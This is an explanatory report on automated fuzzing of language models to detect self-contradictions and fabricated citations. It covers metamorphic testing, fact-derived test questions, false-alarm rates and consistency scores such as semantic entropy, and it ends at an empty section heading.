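# Automated fuzzing of large language models for self-contradiction and fabricated citations

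## What fuzzing is, and why a language model needs a different test for failure

Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a system on many generated or altered inputs and records those that make it fail. Programmers have used it since the late 1980s, mostly to find inputs that crash software. Testers can apply the same procedure to a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. This report covers self-contradictions, which are pairs of statements by the same model that cannot both be true, and fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist. No published tool appears to search for both using all the techniques of a modern fuzzer, so this report has to draw on systems that each do part of the job.

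### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began on a list of projects for a graduate class on operating systems in autumn 1988, according to the archive of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The idea came when rain on a telephone line added stray characters to the commands that one of the researchers was typing from home, and those characters crashed basic programs. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) wrote a program called fuzz that emits random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard UNIX utilities. On the six systems that they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

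Purely random input has a weakness, however. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, note that nonsensical strings are good at reaching shallow, uncommon code but seldom satisfy the text comparisons that lead deeper into a program. A small example shows the problem, and also the remedy that most fuzzers now use. Suppose a program reads a text and tests it twice:

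    if the first character is H:
        if the second character is I:
            crash

If each character can take 256 values, a random pair hits the crash once in 65,536 tries. A coverage-guided fuzzer needs far fewer, because it keeps inputs that make partial progress. It works as follows:

1. Choose a seed, meaning an input from which to make new inputs. Here the seed is "AA".
2. Mutate the seed, that is, change it automatically. The fuzzer might replace one character at random and get "A7" or "QA".
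3. Run the program on the new input.
4. Check whether the program crashed or exceeded a time limit. If it did, save the input and report it.
5. Check which parts of the code ran. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the stock of seeds.
6. Go back to step 1.

Eventually a mutation turns "AA" into "HA". Nothing crashes, but the inner test runs for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps "HA" as a new seed. Another mutation then turns "HA" into "HI". Each change takes about 512 tries on average, because the fuzzer has a one in two chance of picking the right position and a one in 256 chance of picking the right value. The total is about a thousand runs, or somewhat more if the fuzzer divides its time between the two seeds.

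The example is shortened from one in the documentation for *libFuzzer*, a coverage-guided fuzzer in LLVM, a widely used family of compiler tools. The original program has three nested tests and crashes on "HI!". In the log of one run, which started without seeds, the fuzzer reached new code at inputs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and the last entry before the crash is input 1,832. Guessing the three characters at random would take about 16.8 million tries on average.

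Coverage measures how much of a system's behaviour or structure a set of tests has exercised. In ordinary programs it usually means code coverage. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski released in November 2013, made coverage-guided fuzzing popular, and its successor AFL++ works in much the same way. A special compiler inserts recording instructions into the program before testing starts. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison course chapter, explains that these instructions count the moves between basic blocks, which are stretches of code that the program always enters at the top and leaves at the end. If a run passes three times through blocks A, B and C and then through D and E, the instructions record A→B three times, B→C three times, C→A twice, and C→D and D→E once each. An input that produces a move not seen in earlier runs has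 made the program do something new, whatever the output looks like.

AFL's mutations are crude. They flip one to four bits, add or subtract a number from 1 to 35, overwrite bytes with values such as −1 or 127 that the designers thought likely to expose bugs, and splice two inputs together. Crude changes suffice because runs are fast. AFL++ can execute a program more than 3,000 times per second, according to *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The loop doesn't end on its own, and practitioners need further rules for when to stop it and when to count two crashes as one.

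### Crashes as the test of failure

Step 4 of the loop relies on a test oracle, the rule or procedure that decides whether an output is a failure. In ordinary fuzzing, the oracle takes almost no effort to provide. According to AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the fuzzer counts an input as a crash if the operating system stops the program with a fatal signal, and as a hang if the program runs past a time limit, by default at least one second.

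Programmers can catch more errors with sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler builds into the program under test. Some errors don't cause a crash. For instance, a program may read memory beyond the end of a list and carry on with whatever it found there. AddressSanitizer detects this kind of illegal memory use, while UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects operations whose result the programming language does not define, such as arithmetic that exceeds the largest number a variable can hold. LibFuzzer reports a sanitizer failure just as it reports a crash.

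Barr and colleagues call such rules implicit oracles. A tester can apply them without knowing what the program is for, since a crash is an error in nearly any program (exceptions include software meant to provoke crashes). Crash detection works well with random inputs because the rule "do not crash" holds for every input, including those no one has thought about, whereas a rule about the right answer normally covers only some inputs.

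A fuzzer that checks only for crashes and hangs misses wrong results. Miller and colleagues recorded each run as a crash, a hang or a success, and counted any normal exit as a success without checking the output. Recent work has much the same limit. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) used a language model to write test programs for two major compilers, GCC and Clang, and used coverage to steer the search. It found 119 unique bugs, 80 of which developers confirmed. Its oracle looks for abnormal termination and internal-error messages, so it misses cases where a compiler exits normally but produces machine code that does something other than what the source code specifies.

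Compiler fuzzing is productive despite this gap, but for a language model the gap is nearly the whole problem, because a model that gives a false answer still ends normally.

### A target that samples its answers

The target model, meaning the language model under test, also differs from the program in the example because it can give different answers to the same input. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

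Temperature is a setting that controls how much the draw favours the tokens with the highest scores. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

    pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Take a made-up case in which a model must complete the sentence "The Tarnholm Bridge opened in" and only two continuations are possible, "1931" with a score of 2 and "1928" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model gives 1931 in 73% of its answers and 1928 in 27%. At 0.5 the split is 88% to 12%, and at 2 it is 62% to 38%. As the temperature approaches zero, the answer is always 1931.

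Two independent answers to the same question therefore disagree about 39% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 21% of the time at 0.5. Near zero the disagreement vanishes, although the scores have not changed and 1931 may still be the wrong year. A low temperature can thus hide a model's uncertainty without making its answers more accurate. It also doesn't guarantee identical output. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that answers to the same prompt can vary even when the software always picks the most probable token, because of implementation and hardware details.

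Ordinary fuzzers work poorly on nondeterministic targets. According to LLVM's documentation, the code under test should be as deterministic as possible, because random decisions make fuzzing inefficient. AFL++ displays a "stability" score, which is 100% when a program always behaves the same way on the same input. When the score is too low, the fuzzer can no longer distinguish the effects of a mutation from random variation. Language models present the same problem. If a reworded question gets a different answer, the cause may be the new wording or random sampling. To separate the two, the tester also has to ask the original question several times and see how much the answers vary.

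A language model can also fail on a prompt only some of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that the prompt is safe. If a prompt produces a false answer with probability *p*, then *n* independent samples include at least one false answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a prompt that fails one time in twenty, ten samples reveal the failure only 40% of the time, and twenty samples 64%.

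Code coverage does not work well for language models either. A model performs largely the same arithmetic whatever the prompt, so knowing which code ran is of little help in judging whether a test was new. Researchers have tried substitutes such as neuron coverage, which tracks activity inside the network.

### The oracle problem and two ways round it

Hallucination is output that reads as fact but is false or has no basis in any source. Zheng and colleagues use the word somewhat more broadly, to include faulty reasoning and answers that conflict with the text in the prompt. Two made-up examples illustrate the failures defined at the start. In the first, a model gives 1931 as the year the Tarnholm Bridge opened. When asked how long the bridge had been open when war broke out in 1939, it answers eleven years, which puts the opening in 1928. In the second, the model is asked for further reading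 and offers "M. Halvorsen and T. Okoye (2017), 'Thermal Fatigue in Riveted Truss Bridges', *Journal of Structural Heritage*, 12(3), 201–219". Neither the article nor the journal exists.

Each of these outputs is fluent and well formed, and no signal from the operating system separates them from true ones, so the tester has to supply an oracle, a means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Testers often lack a dependable oracle for much ordinary software too, which software engineers call the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) illustrates it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. To confirm that "false" is the right output for 1900, the oracle needs the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. That rule is easy to find, but no such knowledge is at hand for programs that people write precisely because they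 do not know the answer. The usual last resort is for a person to read the output, but a fuzzer can produce more in an hour than a person can check in weeks.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Crash detection is nearly complete, since it rarely rejects correct behaviour, but it is far from sound. The practical ways around the oracle problem are also partial, and they fail in different cases.

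One of them is to compare answers with each other. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the outputs for two related inputs must relate, and a tester can use it without knowing either correct output. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the exponential function. A tester may not know the value of e^0.3, but does know that e^0.3 multiplied by e^−0.3 must equal 1. If the program's two outputs do not multiply to 1, allowing for rounding, the program is faulty. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, at least one is wrong.

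The two dates for the bridge violate the same kind of relation. A comparison can't prove that an answer is correct, however. A faulty program that returned 1 for every input would satisfy the exponential rule, and a model that dated the bridge to 1928 every time would also pass, even if the bridge opened in 1931. The rule must also be one that correct answers always satisfy. If rewording a question subtly changes its meaning, two different answers may both be right, and the oracle raises a false alarm. Random sampling further complicates the comparison. Barr and colleagues describe work on nondeterministic programs that replaces strict equality with looser relations, such as overlap between sets of results, or with statistical tests over many runs.

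The other way is to look the answer up in a register, an outside record such as a library catalogue or a database of published articles. This suits citations especially well, because a reference makes a definite claim that a certain work exists. It also catches a model that names the same non-existent article every time, which comparison misses. But the oracle is incomplete, because a genuine report that no database lists will look invented. It is also not sound as a check on the whole answer, because an existing article may not support the statement the model attached it to. And many claims have no convenient register to check them against.

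Either procedure may use a tester model, a language model that writes prompts or judges answers for the fuzzer. Mughal and Bilal, who reviewed 83 studies of language models that test other software, distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict from the authority behind it, meaning whatever one would cite to defend the verdict. "LLM as a judge" describes only a mechanism. When a tester model compares a reference with a catalogue entry, the authority is the catalogue. When it decides whether two answers conflict, the authority is the answers themselves, which anyone can check. When it judges an answer true or false without consulting a source, the only authority is what it learned in training, and the target model's errors may well come from similar training. Mughal and Bilal present their ranking of authorities as a conceptual argument, not a measured result, so experiments are still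 needed to show how often such verdicts are wrong.

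## Changing a prompt while keeping the right answer known

An ordinary fuzzer can flip bits without regard to their meaning, because no input should crash a program. A fuzzer for language models has to account for meaning. If it changes "Did the Tarnholm Bridge open before 1930?" to ask about the Tarnholm Tunnel, the right answer may change too, so two different replies are no longer evidence of a fault. The choice of mutation therefore determines which test oracle the tester can use.

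### What each kind of mutation lets a tester conclude

The table sorts mutations by what happens to the right answer. All the examples start from the question about the bridge.

| Mutation | New prompt | What the tester can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-preserving (paraphrase, irrelevant context) | "Did the opening of the Tarnholm Bridge take place before 1930?" | The same answer |
| Predictably answer-changing (negation, inverse, combination of facts) | "Did the Tarnholm Bridge open in 1930 or later?" | The opposite answer |
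| Free recombination | "Which engineers criticised the rivets of the Tarnholm Bridge?" | Nothing in particular, so the tester needs an outside check |

The first two rows are based on metamorphic relations. CheckList, an early framework for testing language software, has "invariance" tests for the first row and "directional expectation" tests for the second, according to Zheng and colleagues. MetaQA applies similar changes to the model's answers instead of the questions.

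If paraphrasing a yes-or-no question changes the model's answer, or negating the question leaves the answer unchanged, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. The tester can't tell from this which one it is.

Combining known facts can let a tester check an answer on its own as well as detect a contradiction. Suppose a model agrees that the bridge is in Tarnholm and that Tarnholm is in Norland, but denies that the bridge is in Norland. At least one of the three answers must be wrong. If the tester knows from a reliable source that the first two statements are true, the tester also knows the answer to the third question and can judge the model's reply without comparing it to the other two.

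Freely recombining phrases, as HFuzzer does, can produce prompts on topics that no list of seeds contains, but the new prompts come without expected answers. This matters less for citations, because a tester can look them up in a register whatever the prompt was.

### Deriving new questions from known facts

*Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that starts from known facts, each stored as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). The researchers collected 1,647,206 triples about 54,483 entities from Wikipedia and from Wikidata, a database of structured facts. They sorted them into nine domains, including history, health, mathematics and technology.

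Drowzee then applies five kinds of rule:

- **Negation:** if a statement is true, its denial is false.
- **Symmetry:** if A is different from B, then B is different from A.
- **Inverse:** if Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami, then Murakami was under Brautigan's influence, and the other way round.
- **Transitivity:** if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C.
- **Composition:** several of these steps in a chain, possibly with different relations.

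Prolog, a programming language that works out what follows from a set of facts and rules, carries out the derivations. One of the paper's own test questions shows how this works. It concerns Dmitry Karbyshev, a Russian general, and Louis Bernacchi, an Australian physicist. Written out by hand, the derivation needs two facts:

    (Karbyshev, took part in, World War I)
    (Bernacchi, took part in, World War I)

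A composite rule states that if X took part in a war and Y took part in the same war, then X and Y have a war in common. From the two facts it follows that

    (Karbyshev, shared a war with, Bernacchi)

Drowzee puts the derived triple into a question template, and a language model can smooth the wording. The resulting question is roughly "Is it true that Karbyshev and Bernacchi took part in the same war?", and the expected answer is yes. A second template replaces "the same" with "totally different", which changes the expected answer to no. Few texts are likely to mention both men, so the model being tested probably has to combine facts instead of recalling a sentence.

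The rules guarantee true conclusions only when the triples they start from are true. The paper illustrates its negation rule with the triple that Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, a claim it elsewhere gives as an example of a hallucination. If such a triple entered the database, Drowzee would mark correct answers about it as errors. Every verdict therefore depends on the accuracy of Wikipedia and Wikidata.

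### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck. Drowzee therefore prompts the model to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and then list the facts it used. Drowzee counts a refusal as correct. For any other reply, it extracts triples from the listed facts and builds a graph with entities as nodes and relations as edges. It then builds a second graph from the true facts and compares the two.

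The comparison uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in both together:

    J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

One oracle applies this formula to the edges and the other to the nodes. Drowzee reports a hallucination if either score falls below 0.8. It attributes a low edge score to faulty inference and a low node score to faulty knowledge.

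Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, correctly answered that Karbyshev and Bernacchi had a war in common. But it also stated that Karbyshev, who died in 1945, was born in 1960 and fought in the Chechen Wars and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and it credited these claims to BBC News and *The Moscow Times*. An oracle that checked only the word "yes" would have passed this reply despite its invented facts and sources.

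The model said that Karbyshev fought in Chechnya and Ukraine and that Bernacchi fought in both world wars. A simplified calculation using only these statements gives six nodes (two men and four wars). All three nodes in the true graph above are among the six, so the node score is 3/6, or 0.5. Both graphs contain only the relation "took part in", so the edge score is 1. The reply therefore fails on knowledge and passes on inference, which matches the paper's classification.

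The same formula can penalise a correct reply. For example, Karbyshev also served in World War II, and a reply that mentioned this would add a fourth node to the three in the true graph and score 0.75, below the threshold. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether Drowzee would report an error here. The true graph may contain more facts than the two in the derivation, and Li and colleagues also describe 0.8 as the similarity at which two triples count as equivalent.

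The researchers tested Drowzee's threshold on 270 replies, 30 from each domain, and it classified all of them correctly. From this they estimated that Drowzee is right 99.6% of the time when it reports a hallucination. They used Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one success and one failure to the results, giving 271/272. However, they had chosen the threshold using the same 270 replies, so the estimate does not come from an independent test. In a separate comparison on 100 hand-checked cases, Drowzee was right every time, while FActScore, which splits a text into small claims and looks each one up, was right in 97%. That result is encouraging, but 100 cases are few for a tool meant to produce thousands of questions.

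### Hallucination rates in 2024 and the extension to time

Li and colleagues ran 7,200 test questions on six models in the 2024 study. The hallucination rate ranged from 24.7% for GPT-4 to 59.8% for Mistral 7B. The rate can exceed 50% on yes-or-no questions because a correct answer with false reasoning counts as a failure. Refusals lower the rate, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. All six models date from 2023, so the rates do not describe current systems.

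The researchers set the temperature to zero and asked each question once. To check whether one run was enough, they put 1,440 of the questions to GPT-3.5 five times each and found no significant differences between the runs. They attributed about half of the hallucinations to faulty inference and about 40% to false knowledge, with some overlap. This breakdown is less reliable than the overall rates because GPT-4 helped classify the hallucinations, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers on only about 71% of a sample of 100.

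*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) added three models and 1,800 questions about time. The questions use metric temporal logic, a notation for stating when something happens and within what numerical limits. In this notation, "finally" means that an event is under way at some point in a period, "globally" means that it is under way throughout, "next" refers to the following year, and "until" links two events.

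Suppose an event lasts from year *s* to year *e*, and the question concerns the period from *a* to *b* years after a starting year *t*. The right answer is yes in these cases:

    finally:   s − b ≤ t ≤ e − a
    globally:  s − a ≤ t ≤ e − b

The Victorian era lasted from 1837 to 1901. The answer to whether it was under way at any point from 0 to 40 years after 1800 is yes, as it would be for any starting year from 1797 to 1901. The answer to whether it was under way throughout the period from 30 to 50 years after 1800 is no, because the starting year would have to be between 1807 and 1851. Drowzee can nest such statements inside one another and still compute the answer.

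One of the paper's examples needs only one operator. The question was whether the television series *Ben 10* aired between the first and third years after 2000. The series first ran from 2005 to 2008. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 gave these dates correctly and then stated that they fell between 2001 and 2003.

The following rates come from the 2025 paper, which repeats the figures for the six original models.

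| Model | Questions without temporal logic | Questions with temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.9% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 34.2% | 39.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 28.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.6% | 37.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 23.9% |

The paper describes a lower failure rate for every model on the temporal questions, but the rate for Llama 2 70B rose. The average depends heavily on the mix of operators, so the other models' lower rates are not good evidence that questions about time are easier. Models failed on 0% to 9% of questions whose outermost operator was a negation and on 27% to 45% of "until" questions, so a test set with more negations would have lowered every model's average failure rate.

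### How many reported failures are false alarms

Most testers have no database of facts from which to derive questions, so they more often change an existing text and compare the model's outputs for the two versions. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, examined this approach by searching 1,024 papers, selecting 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language software, and compiling a catalogue of 191 relations.

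They ran 36 of these relations on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. The models had to answer questions about a passage, decide whether one sentence followed from another, rate the sentiment of a text, or name the relation between two entities. Each of the 561,267 tests compared the outputs for an original input and at least one changed version.

On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rate varied much more between relations, from 0% to 80%. It was 17% for paraphrases and 27% for added negations. The highest rate came from swapping two entities, after which the model should name the opposite relation, as when "parent of" becomes "child of".

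In one of the 36 relations, the tester submits the same input twice and expects equivalent outputs. This still produced violations in 10% of tests, which shows how much random sampling and imperfect comparison can contribute to the violation rate. One can't simply subtract this 10% from the 18%, because the relations cover different mixtures of tasks.

Cho and colleagues inspected 967 of the violations by hand and judged that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. They sampled up to three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so a relation with thousands of violations counted for no more than one with a handful. The 38% is therefore not an exact estimate of the share of false alarms among all the reported failures. As a rough correction, it would reduce the failure rate from 18% to about 11%.

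Such a share is not unusual. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 57% in the earlier studies of language software that Cho and colleagues list. Reports without a hand check are therefore hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues report that in a preliminary evaluation of PromptOps, a testing tool, small changes to yes-or-no questions altered the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in over 30% of cases in some settings. A reader can't tell how many of those reversals were errors without knowing how many of the changes preserved the right answer.

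The most common cause of false alarms was invalid mutants, which are changed inputs that break the assumption behind the test. In one example, a mutation meant to add a mild spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. A model that does not recognise the word has not contradicted its answer to the original question. Mutations can also change too little. If a tester removes a keyword and expects a different answer, but the rest of the text still supports the old one, the model is right to repeat it.

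Other false alarms came from how outputs were compared. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were in meaning. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the score was too low when two outputs said in different words that the answer was unknown. In naming relations, 24% arose because several labels can be correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

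The tests also missed many errors. The researchers had labelled data, so they could check the answer to each original input. It was wrong in roughly 37% of the tests, made up of about 10% in which the comparison reported a violation and 27% in which the outputs satisfied the relation despite the wrong answer. The comparison also reported violations in 11% of tests where the original answer was correct. Some of these violations came from real errors in the answer to the changed input, which the labels did not cover.

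### Three hard cases

A paraphrase can change what a question takes for granted, known as its presupposition. For example, rewording "Did cars use the Tarnholm Bridge after 1950?" as "Did cars continue to use the Tarnholm Bridge after 1950?" adds the presupposition that cars used the bridge earlier. If the bridge first opened to cars in 1951, a good answer to the original question is yes, while a good answer to the paraphrase is no, or a correction. A tester who expects identical answers will wrongly count this difference as an error.

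Templates can cause similar trouble. Drowzee asked Mistral 7B whether Canada "could have been under jurisdiction by the 1874 Canadian federal election". The expected answer was yes, because the election applied to Canada, but the question seems to presuppose that an election can have jurisdiction over a country, so a careful reader might say no. Mistral 7B answered no for the mistaken reason that Canada did not exist as a nation until much later, even though its own list of facts placed the Canadian Confederation in 1867. If it had objected to the wording instead, its reply would have been better but might still have been counted as a hallucination.

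Negation causes false alarms when its scope, the part of the sentence it denies, is ambiguous. Suppose three of a bridge's four piers survived a flood. "Every pier survived" is then false, so the tester expects the model to accept its negation. But "Every pier did not survive" can mean either that at least one pier collapsed, which is true, or that all of them did, which is false. A model that adopts the second reading rejects both statements, and the oracle wrongly reports a contradiction. The tester can avoid this by writing "It is false that every pier survived".

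Replacing a word with its antonym is riskier still, because many antonyms are not strict opposites. In the 2024 paper, Drowzee changes a question about whether Crohn's disease and Huntington's disease could share similar symptoms to ask whether their symptoms are "totally different". The 2025 paper gives the same example without "totally". Two diseases can share some symptoms and differ in others, so a model could correctly answer yes to both questions, and a test that requires opposite answers would count this as an error.

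Even a clear negation in a question can make the first word of the reply unreliable. If asked "Did the Victorian era not happen in 1800?", one person may say "Yes, it did not" and another "No, it did not", and both are right. An oracle that checks only for "yes" would mark the second reply wrong. Drowzee also compares the stated facts, which may help explain why its negation questions produced so few reported failures.

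An expected answer can also become outdated. Murakami had not won the Nobel Prize when Li and colleagues wrote, and they point out that a test set would need correcting if he ever did. Drowzee can regenerate its questions from a new copy of Wikipedia, but a model trained before the award would then fail the question because its knowledge was old, not because it had invented anything. If the database is outdated instead, a newer model's correct answer counts as a hallucination. Whether an outdated answer should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test, because such an answer may mislead a user but is weak evidence that the model tends to fabricate.

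Putting a date in the question removes most of the difficulty, and the temporal questions in the 2025 paper all name a year. The expected answers can still go out of date. The paper's worked example finds the years outside the Victorian era by taking the years 1 to 2024 as all of history and removing 1837 to 1901. If nobody updated the end year, the rule would imply that 2025 was not outside the Victorian era.

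### Filtering out invalid mutants

Cho and colleagues discarded a test if its inputs or outputs did not meet the conditions of the relation. They also set the similarity thresholds to keep 75% of the real failures in a set of trial data, accepting the loss of the rest in exchange for fewer false alarms. The 38% figure already reflects these precautions, so they clearly left many invalid mutants in place.

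Rerunning failed tests does not solve the problem either. The researchers reran each of 99,099 failed tests nine times. Among the violations they had labelled by hand, keeping only those that failed in all ten runs would retain 46% of the false alarms from invalid mutants but only 21% of the real faults. Invalid mutants can keep failing because, if a mutation has changed the right answer, a model that answers correctly will violate the relation every time. Repetition works better against false alarms caused by errors in comparing outputs, since at most 11% of these in any category failed in all ten runs.

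A more promising approach is to rank failures by how well the relation that produced them has performed. Cho and colleagues recommend prioritising relations that produce many failures and few false alarms, such as inserting a word that should leave the answer unchanged, or capitalising the nouns and adjectives in a text, which should strengthen its sentiment. They also suggest ranking failures by how dissimilar the two outputs are.

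Testers can also check the generated questions. According to Zheng and colleagues, CQ2A, a system for testing question-answering software, has a language model write questions from a passage, then filters out false positives with a consistency check. A tester model can apply such a filter to every mutant, but it may misread an ambiguous question in the same way as the model that wrote it. Checking by hand is slower, but testers need only check a sample, if it is large enough for its purpose. Cho and colleagues checked three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, which gave a useful overall figure but was too few to show how often any one combination produces a false alarm.

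## What counts as self-contradiction and how it is measured

Two statements by the same model count as a self-contradiction only if they are about the same matter and cannot both be true. Many answers differ without contradicting each other, so treating every difference as a failure overstates how often a model contradicts itself.

Statements are "about the same matter" if they describe the same thing, at the same time and in the same sense. "The Tarnholm Bridge carries 300 trains a day" and "The Tarnholm Bridge carries 40 trains a day" conflict only if both refer to the same period. "Cannot both be true" excludes statements that differ only in wording, such as "The bridge opened in 1931" and "1931 was the year the bridge opened", or only in detail, such as "1931" and "May 1931".

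Changes of emphasis are harder to classify. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a generator of test conversations, counts a model as contradicting itself if it first calls something the "primary factor" and later calls it "one of several factors". Both descriptions can be literally true, because the most important factor may be one of several. The change might still mislead a reader, but a tester who includes such cases is measuring something broader than contradiction.

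Answers that express uncertainty need similar care. "I don't know" makes no claim about when the bridge opened, so it cannot contradict "1931". "Possibly 1931" and "possibly 1928" are also compatible. But "probably 1931" and "probably 1928" conflict if "probably" means more likely than not, because two different opening years can't both be more likely than not.

A correction differs from a contradiction in that the model withdraws its earlier statement. If it replies "I gave 1928 earlier, but that was wrong", the tester should record an error and a correction. The correction is justified if the model has a good reason for it, such as a document the user supplied or a mistake in its arithmetic. If the model switches to 1931 without withdrawing the earlier date, it has contradicted itself.

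### Four settings

Contradictions within one answer are the hardest to excuse, because the earlier statement is already part of the model's input when it generates the later one.

When a model is sampled repeatedly on the same prompt, it generates each answer without access to the others. A contradiction between these samples shows that the model gives substantial probability to incompatible answers.

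Between answers to equivalent prompts, a clash may also come from the change of wording.

In a later turn of a conversation, the model can still see its earlier answers, but the user has added something since. A new argument or document may justify a different answer, but insistence alone usually does not.

### Splitting, pairing and judging

The same basic procedure works in all four settings:

1. Split each answer into claims that state one fact each.
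2. Pair the claims that concern the same matter.
3. Judge whether the two claims in each pair can both be true.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Splitting answers into separate claims matters most for long answers. "It opened in 1931 and carried trains until 1960" contains two claims, and another answer may agree with one and contradict the other. The tester also has to replace "it" with "the Tarnholm Bridge", or the claims will be hard to interpret on their own.

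Pairing keeps the number of comparisons manageable. An answer with 40 claims contains 780 possible pairs, most of them about unrelated matters. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) had to avoid comparing unrelated claims when they tested GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. They used a language model to write questions that each claim would answer, collected three new answers to each question, and compared these with the original claim. If the model had simply rewritten each sentence, it might have described a person's family one time and their profession the next.

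The judging step usually relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment classifier is a model trained to label a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and a general-purpose language model can be prompted to do the same. For example, "May 1931" entails "1931", "1931" contradicts "1928", and "1931" is neutral towards "the bridge has four piers". Judging claims in pairs misses inconsistencies that appear only when three or more are combined, such as the claims that the bridge is in Tarnholm, that Tarnholm is in Norland, and that the bridge is outside Norland.

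The simplest score is the contradiction rate, which is the contradictory share of pairs:

    R = contradictory pairs / pairs on the same matter

If a model answers one question *K* times with one claim each, there are *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs.

Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of the answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, then

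    H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The result is 0 when all *K* answers mean the same thing and log₂ *K* when they all differ in meaning (3.32 bits for ten answers). The researchers used this discrete version for GPT-4 because they had no access to its output probabilities. Their standard version also uses the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, helps separate wrong answers from right ones. Farquhar and colleagues compared several scores on this task, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.691.

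Studies calculate semantic entropy in different ways, so their scores are not always comparable. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by its maximum to give a score from 0 to 1. The algorithm in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing cluster, so the order of the answers may affect the result. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) replaces entailment with a numerical measure of similarity and a threshold of 0.75. Such a measure may group two otherwise identical sentences when one contains "1931" and the other "1928".

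### Two scores for the same ten answers

Suppose a tester asks a model ten times when the Tarnholm Bridge opened and gets these answers:

| Answer | Times given | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "In 1931" | 4 | 0.4 |
| "In May 1931" | 3 | 0.3 |
| "In the early 1930s" | 2 | 0.2 |
| "In 1928" | 1 | 0.1 |

The ten answers form 45 pairs. Only the nine pairs that include "1928" are contradictory, so the contradiction rate is 9/45, or 20%.

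For semantic entropy, the four kinds of answer form four clusters. "May 1931" entails "1931", for instance, but "1931" does not entail "May 1931". The entropy is

    H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1)
      ≈ 1.85 bits

Suppose a second model answers "1931" five times and "1928" five times. Its contradiction rate is 25/45, or 56%, and its semantic entropy is 1 bit. The first model is therefore more consistent by contradiction rate but less consistent by semantic entropy.

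The rankings disagree mainly because two-way entailment treats a difference in detail as a difference in meaning. If the tester merged the nine compatible answers, the first model's entropy would fall to 0.47 bits. Farquhar and colleagues report a real case in which a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method wrongly classed the model as uncertain.

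The two scores can rank models differently even when all the clusters contradict one another. A model that answers "1931" seven times and "1928", "1935" and "1940" once each has a contradiction rate of 53% and an entropy of 1.36 bits. Its contradiction rate is slightly lower than that of the model that splits evenly between two years, but its entropy is higher because entropy gives more weight to rare answers.

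A tester could also report the share of answers that contradict at least one other answer. In the table this is 100%, since "1928" contradicts every other answer. This score depends heavily on the number of samples. If a model answers "1928" one time in ten and "1931" otherwise, two samples contradict each other 18% of the time, but ten samples contain at least one contradiction 65% of the time.

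### The founding study

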